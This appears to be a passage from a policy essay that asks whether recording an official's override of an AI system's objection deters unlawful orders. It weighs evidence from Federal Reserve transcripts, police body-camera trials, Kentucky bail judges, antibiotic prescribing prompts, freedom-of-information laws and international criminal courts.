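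The Horizon inquiry shows how a record can partly replace a missing witness. Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's former chief lawyer, lives in Australia and declined to give oral evidence. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the chair, Sir Wyn Williams, said he had no adequate means of compelling her. He could still compare her written statement with the "extensive contemporaneous documentation" he had received. The solicitors' regulator has since referred her to a disciplinary tribunal for failing to co-operate fully.

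Ministers usually decide whether to hold an inquiry, what it may examine and whether some of its evidence stays secret. An official whose party remains in power may therefore never face an inquiry. Congress can investigate without the president's permission, but a committee controlled by the president's party may not want to.

An inquiry can hinder a later trial by compelling people to testify, as Congress did with Oliver North. But an entry made at 02:14 on the night of the strike would exist before any inquiry questioned the colonel. A prosecutor who had secured her own copy before that questioning could still use it, whatever the colonel told the inquiry.

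## Whether records deter officials or move decisions elsewhere

Any trial would come years after the order, so the record can deter the colonel only if it matters to her at 02:14, when she is deciding whether to override the system. Supporters of override records expect her to hesitate, while doubters expect her to move the decision to a telephone call to keep it off the record. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction on officials who use an AI system that objects. The available evidence concerns central bankers, police officers, judges and doctors who knew that someone would keep a record, and commanders who had reason to fear an international court.

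### How much the record adds to the chance of conviction

Suppose, using invented figures, that 9 per cent of unlawful orders lead to a case that reaches judgment. Courts convict in 40 per cent of those cases when they have no override record and in 70 per cent when they have one. The record survives 80 per cent of the time, and when it doesn't, the conviction rate is 40 per cent.

- Without a record, the chance of conviction is 0.09 × 0.40, or 3.6 per cent.
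- With a record, it is 0.09 × (0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.40), or about 5.8 per cent.
- If officials' attempts to avoid the record halve its survival to 40 per cent, it is 0.09 × (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.40), or about 4.7 per cent.

The record's effect on convictions is the chance of a case multiplied by the chance that the record survives and by the 30-point difference it makes in court. The record produces one extra conviction for about every 46 unlawful orders if its chance of survival is 80 per cent, and one for about every 93 if that chance is 40 per cent.

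| Change to the assumptions | Chance of conviction |
|---|---|
| No record | 3.6% |
| Record survives 80% of the time | 5.8% |
| Record always survives | 6.3% |
| Twice as many cases, no record | 7.2% |
| Twice as many cases, record survives 80% of the time | 11.5% |

Only 9 per cent of orders reach a judgment, so the chance of conviction could not exceed 9 per cent even if the record always survived and always led to a conviction in court. Doubling the number of cases would therefore raise that chance more than any improvement to the log.

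An official under pressure would hardly notice an extra two percentage points in the risk of conviction. Harsher sentences are unlikely to make up for such a small increase, since criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Most of the deterrence would have to come from consequences that are more likely than a conviction and happen sooner. If a lawyer from outside headquarters telephoned the morning after half of all overrides, the colonel would be more than eight times as likely to have to explain herself as to be convicted.

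A record could also lead to more cases if a copy goes to someone with the power to start one. If that raised the chance of a judgment from 9 to 15 per cent, the chance of conviction would be 9.6 per cent, again assuming 80 per cent survival.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. It consists of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the presidents of its twelve regional banks, though only 12 of these 19 members vote at any one time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes, but in October 1993 most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the transcripts after a five-year delay, and members soon assumed it would do the same with everything they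 said from then on.

Economists could therefore compare how the same people talked before and after they knew. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, did this for meetings from 1989 to 1997, at which the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed an interest rate and the others responded. They found that members were less likely to voice disagreement with him after 1993, even allowing for the state of the economy. Members' votes did not change in the same way, which makes sense because the Federal Reserve had always published the votes.

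*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) used software to analyse the same period. When members discussed what to do about interest rates, the average member spoke 30 per cent more words and cited 45 per cent more numbers, but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Members seem to have been reading out prepared remarks and arguing less, although staff had begun to edit the transcripts lightly and may have cut some short interruptions.

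Other things changed in those years too, so Hansen and his co-authors compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that people still building a reputation care more about who will read the transcript. The newer members brought more figures and a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy, but they interjected less and used less dissenting language in the discussion of interest rates. Average use of dissenting language across all 19 members hardly changed, which is somewhat at odds with the earlier finding. Colleagues, especially Greenspan, also took up the newer members' topics more than before. Hansen and his co-authors concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity.

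This is fairly encouraging for override records. These people prepared more carefully even though none of them risked punishment for what they said and publication was five years away. But the conformity is a warning, because a young staff officer who shares the AI system's doubts might keep quiet and leave the objection to the software if the log also recorded her name.

Greenspan had predicted that members would start settling their positions in private conversations before meetings. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, argued that this had happened. In their model, experts who want to look competent try to hide their disagreements, because the public takes agreement as a sign of competence. If the meeting is public, they agree on a line before it starts. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan visited the governors before meetings.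 Greenspan later used a Monday session with the governors, without the regional presidents, which Meyer called "a much truer give-and-take".

Swank and his co-authors counted dissents by voting members in 32 meetings before the change and 32 after it. Subtracting the governors' dissents from these totals gives the presidents' dissents.

| Dissents | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
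| Spoken, governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Spoken, regional presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Votes, governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Votes, regional presidents | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Spoken dissent fell much further among the governors, who worked in the same buildings as Greenspan and could easily talk to him alone, as one would expect if the debate had moved into private. But dissenting votes also fell, even though votes were already public, so something besides the transcripts probably contributed. The Clinton administration, for instance, was appointing new governors at the time. Meyer arrived after 1993, so he can't say how common private talks were before then.

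Hansen and colleagues doubt that private talks explain their results, which became stronger when they left out the governors and studied only the presidents. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) offers another explanation for the united front, the chair's unusual power over the final decision. So there is good evidence that the transcripts changed how members behaved in the meeting, but the evidence that the argument moved elsewhere is mostly anecdotal.

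### Police officers with cameras

Body cameras are closer to the colonel's situation because disciplinary boards and prosecutors can use the footage. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock studied 2,224 officers in Washington, DC. The police department chose 1,189 of them at random to receive cameras. Those officers did use them, uploading about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others.

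The cameras made no detectable difference to how officers behaved. The best estimate was 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers with cameras, but the uncertainty ranges from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints from the public did not clearly change either.

Yokum and colleagues considered several explanations for why the cameras did not reduce force. Officers may forget about the camera. About a third of calls brought together officers with and without cameras, so those without may have behaved better as well, but force did not fall in either group after the cameras arrived. Bystanders with phones may already have had whatever effect cameras can have, but the body cameras made no difference even at night, when fewer people are filming. Officers also may not have expected the footage to get them into trouble.

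Other trials suggest that it matters who controls the camera. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) re-examined ten trials, involving 2,122 officers, that randomly assigned shifts to have cameras or not. On camera shifts, officers were supposed to record every encounter and tell people they were recording. On average the cameras had no effect on the use of force, but the results varied a lot between sites, and many officers had not followed the rules.

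| What officers did | Sites | Force on camera shifts, compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recording rules | 3 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, and followed the rules on other shifts | 3 (4 in the paper's abstract) | 71% higher |
| Ignored the rules on both kinds of shift | 4 | No difference |

Nobody randomised how much choice officers had, and a department that can get its officers to follow a recording rule may be better at controlling them in other ways. The 71 per cent is also hard to interpret because officers reported their own use of force. An officer who knows there is footage has a reason to report a struggle she might otherwise have left out, which would raise the count without any increase in violence. Officers in Washington mostly followed their recording rules, but force did not fall there.

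Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, reviewed 30 studies. On average, police use of force was 6.8 per cent lower with cameras, but the plausible range was from 19.5 per cent lower to 7.9 per cent higher. Complaints against officers fell by 16.6 per cent, but Lum and colleagues could not tell whether officers had behaved better or people had become less willing to complain. They thought cameras might reduce force more where officers had little choice about recording.

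A government could apply this by not letting officials choose which requests go to the logged system. The Washington result suggests that removing that choice may be necessary but isn't always enough.

### Judges and doctors who had to give reasons

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score when deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial. If the score was low or moderate, the judge was supposed to release the defendant without money bail or give a reason for not doing so. This rule is quite close to an override screen, since the judge's name was already on the decision.

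Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed their practice sharply at first and then drifted back towards their old habits. If judges had followed the recommendations, roughly 90 per cent of defendants would have been released without paying bail, but only about 29 per cent were released this way at the first decision. A judge's stated reason could apparently be as short as "flight risk". The law changed several other things at the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of requiring a reason.

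The judges' incentives may explain the drift. A judge may read in the newspaper about a killing by someone they released, but will probably hear nothing more about a harmless person they jailed. Alex Albright, who also studied Kentucky, found that a recommendation to release made judges more lenient in borderline cases. She suggested that the recommendation gave them cover if the defendant committed another crime. An official might value an AI system's lack of objection for the same reason.

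Doctors responded better to a similar requirement. In a trial published in 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues randomly assigned 47 medical practices in Boston and Los Angeles to different ways of discouraging antibiotics for illnesses that antibiotics don't help, such as colds. In one version, the software prompted the doctor for a written justification, which went into the patient's record. If the doctor wrote nothing, the software recorded that there was no justification.

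Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing in the practices with this prompt fell from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent of visits. It also fell in practices with no intervention, from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent, so the prompt accounts for about 7 percentage points of the drop. A year after the researchers switched it off, the rate had risen to about 10 per cent and most of the advantage over the practices with no intervention had gone.

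Both groups only had to type a few words. The doctors probably already agreed that antibiotics don't cure colds, so the prompt held them to a standard they accepted. Many Kentucky judges may have thought the score was wrong or the law was too lenient. If that explains the difference, override records would work best on officials who respect the rule but are about to break it in haste, and less well on officials who reject it, as Keitel did.

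### Whether disclosure laws empty the files

Officials often claim that freedom-of-information laws make them write less down. Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's law in 2000, came to regret it because he thought ministers and officials could no longer debate frankly on paper. If he is right, override records could have the same effect, since outsiders could ask for them too.

Researchers have found less of a chilling effect on record-keeping than officials describe. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover interviewed officials for *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010) and found little evidence of a general chilling effect. Officials had other reasons to keep records, including the trouble they would be in if something went wrong and they had no record to show. In *In Search of the Chill* (2003), three Canadian archivists compared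 federal files from before and after a 1983 access law and found little sign that the law had changed them.

Neither method is good at finding what people left out. An official who avoids writing things down may not admit it to a researcher, and an archivist can't compare a file with a conversation that nobody recorded. Files could also stay the same on average while the few dangerous ones became thinner. A parliamentary committee that reviewed the British law in 2012 heard firm claims on both sides and could not settle the question.

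Judging by these studies, officials are unlikely to abandon a logged AI system altogether, because they need it for their work and the log often protects them. But the studies provide the weakest evidence about unusual decisions, which are mostly what investigators will want to see.

### Fear of an international court

Officials' fear of prosecution is harder to study than their fear of embarrassment. Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons made the best-known attempt in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016). They compared the numbers of civilians that governments and rebel groups deliberately killed in countries with recent civil wars. Governments that had joined the court tended to kill fewer. Rebel groups also seemed to hold back if they wanted to be seen as legitimate, for example because they hoped to run a state.

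Jo and Simmons distinguished the fear of going to prison from what they called social deterrence, the fear of losing aid, allies or public support. Social deterrence probably matters a good deal, since the court has convicted very few people. This fits the calculation above, where the chance of conviction was too small to deter much by itself. But governments choose whether to join the court, and a government planning a massacre has good reason to stay out. Statistical adjustments can reduce the resulting selection bias but probably can't remove it.

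In the former Yugoslavia, perpetrators who knew about an international court hid their victims' bodies. Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys after capturing Srebrenica in July 1995. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had existed for two years, and that month it indicted the Bosnian Serb leaders, Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, for earlier crimes. In August, Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the Security Council aerial photographs of what appeared to be fresh graves.

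In September and October, soldiers dug up many of the bodies with heavy machinery and reburied them in more remote places. The machines broke the bodies apart, so investigators later found pieces of the same man in different graves. They linked the new graves to the old ones by comparing soil, shell cases and strips of cloth that the killers had used as blindfolds. Prosecutors later connected the reburials to five tonnes of diesel released by a written army order of 14 September.

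Serbian leaders received an even clearer warning about Kosovo. On 26 March 1999, two days after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, the tribunal's chief prosecutor, Louise Arbour, wrote to President Slobodan Milošević and other senior officials, reminding them of their duty to prevent and punish crimes. The killings continued, and that spring police loaded the bodies of Kosovo Albanians into trucks and drove them to Serbia. In April, a refrigerated truck containing more than 80 bodies surfaced in the Danube. After Milošević lost power, investigators found over 700 more bodies at a police training ground near Belgrade. In 2011 the tribunal convicted Vlastimir Đorđević, a senior police official, of crimes in Kosovo and found that he had played a leading part in hiding the bodies.

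The reburials don't refute Jo and Simmons, because the same court can restrain one commander and make another more careful about evidence. Failures of deterrence are also easier to see, because they leave graves, and nobody can count the massacres that commanders decided against. But Arbour's letter was about as strong a notice as an official can receive, and it did not stop the killings. An automatic objection on a screen would presumably have had less effect on the same people.

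Hiding the bodies took drivers, excavator operators and fuel, and some of the people involved later testified. Using the telephone to avoid an AI log would take far fewer people.

### Studies of AI overrides

In 2009, Arkin and colleagues were running experiments to test whether people who used the responsibility advisor kept more closely to the laws of war than people who did not. They do not appear to have published the results, though a thesis or a report to the Army might contain them. The comparison would have measured the effect of the whole advisor, including its explanations, not the effect of the log alone.

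No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied whether a system logs an official's override and then measured what the official decided. The mock-juror experiments measured how other people judge someone who ignored a warning. The hospital studies counted how often doctors overrode alerts, but did not compare doctors who knew someone would review their overrides with doctors who didn't.

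### Control, sanctions and ways around the record

| Setting | Who controlled the recording | Likely consequence | Way around it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Staff | Certain publication after five years, no punishment | Private talks | More preparation, less argument |
| Cameras in Washington, DC | Officers, under strict rules they mostly followed | Discipline possible, likelihood unclear | Leaving the camera off | No detectable change |
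| Cameras at sites that followed the rules | Officers, with almost no choice | The same | The same | 37% less force |
| Cameras at sites where officers chose | Officers | The same | Easy, since officers could choose | 71% more force |
| Kentucky judges | The court system | Very little | A stock phrase | Early change, then drift |
| Antibiotic prompts | The software | Colleagues might read the reason | Recording a different illness | Less prescribing while the prompt ran |
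| Disclosure laws | Officials who wrote the files | Possible embarrassment | Talking instead | Little visible change |
| Srebrenica and Kosovo | The perpetrators held most of the evidence | Prosecution possible | Moving the bodies | Killing, then concealment |

These settings differ in many ways, so the table can't show which difference caused which result. The results are consistent with the view that recording works better when the person recorded can't switch it off, but the Washington trial, which was large and well designed, is a clear exception.

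Punishment seems to matter less than one might expect. The central bankers and doctors changed their behaviour when the worst likely consequence was that someone would read what they had said or written. The perpetrators in Bosnia and Kosovo faced far heavier sanctions, but they were also much more committed to what they were doing and had the staff and machinery to hide it.

A caseworker about to stop someone's benefits is probably more like the doctors. She accepts the rule, gains little by breaking it, and would find it tedious to work around the system, so having to sign an override may be enough to make her check the file. A minister who has decided to do something criminal is more like the commanders, and can find someone willing to act without the system.

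If the colonel believes the clinic is empty, she has no reason to hide the order, and knowing that a lawyer may call in the morning might lead her to read the surveillance reports before she signs. If she already suspects that patients are inside, the possibility of that call gives her a reason to telephone the captain instead. The record would therefore probably prevent more honest mistakes than deliberate crimes.
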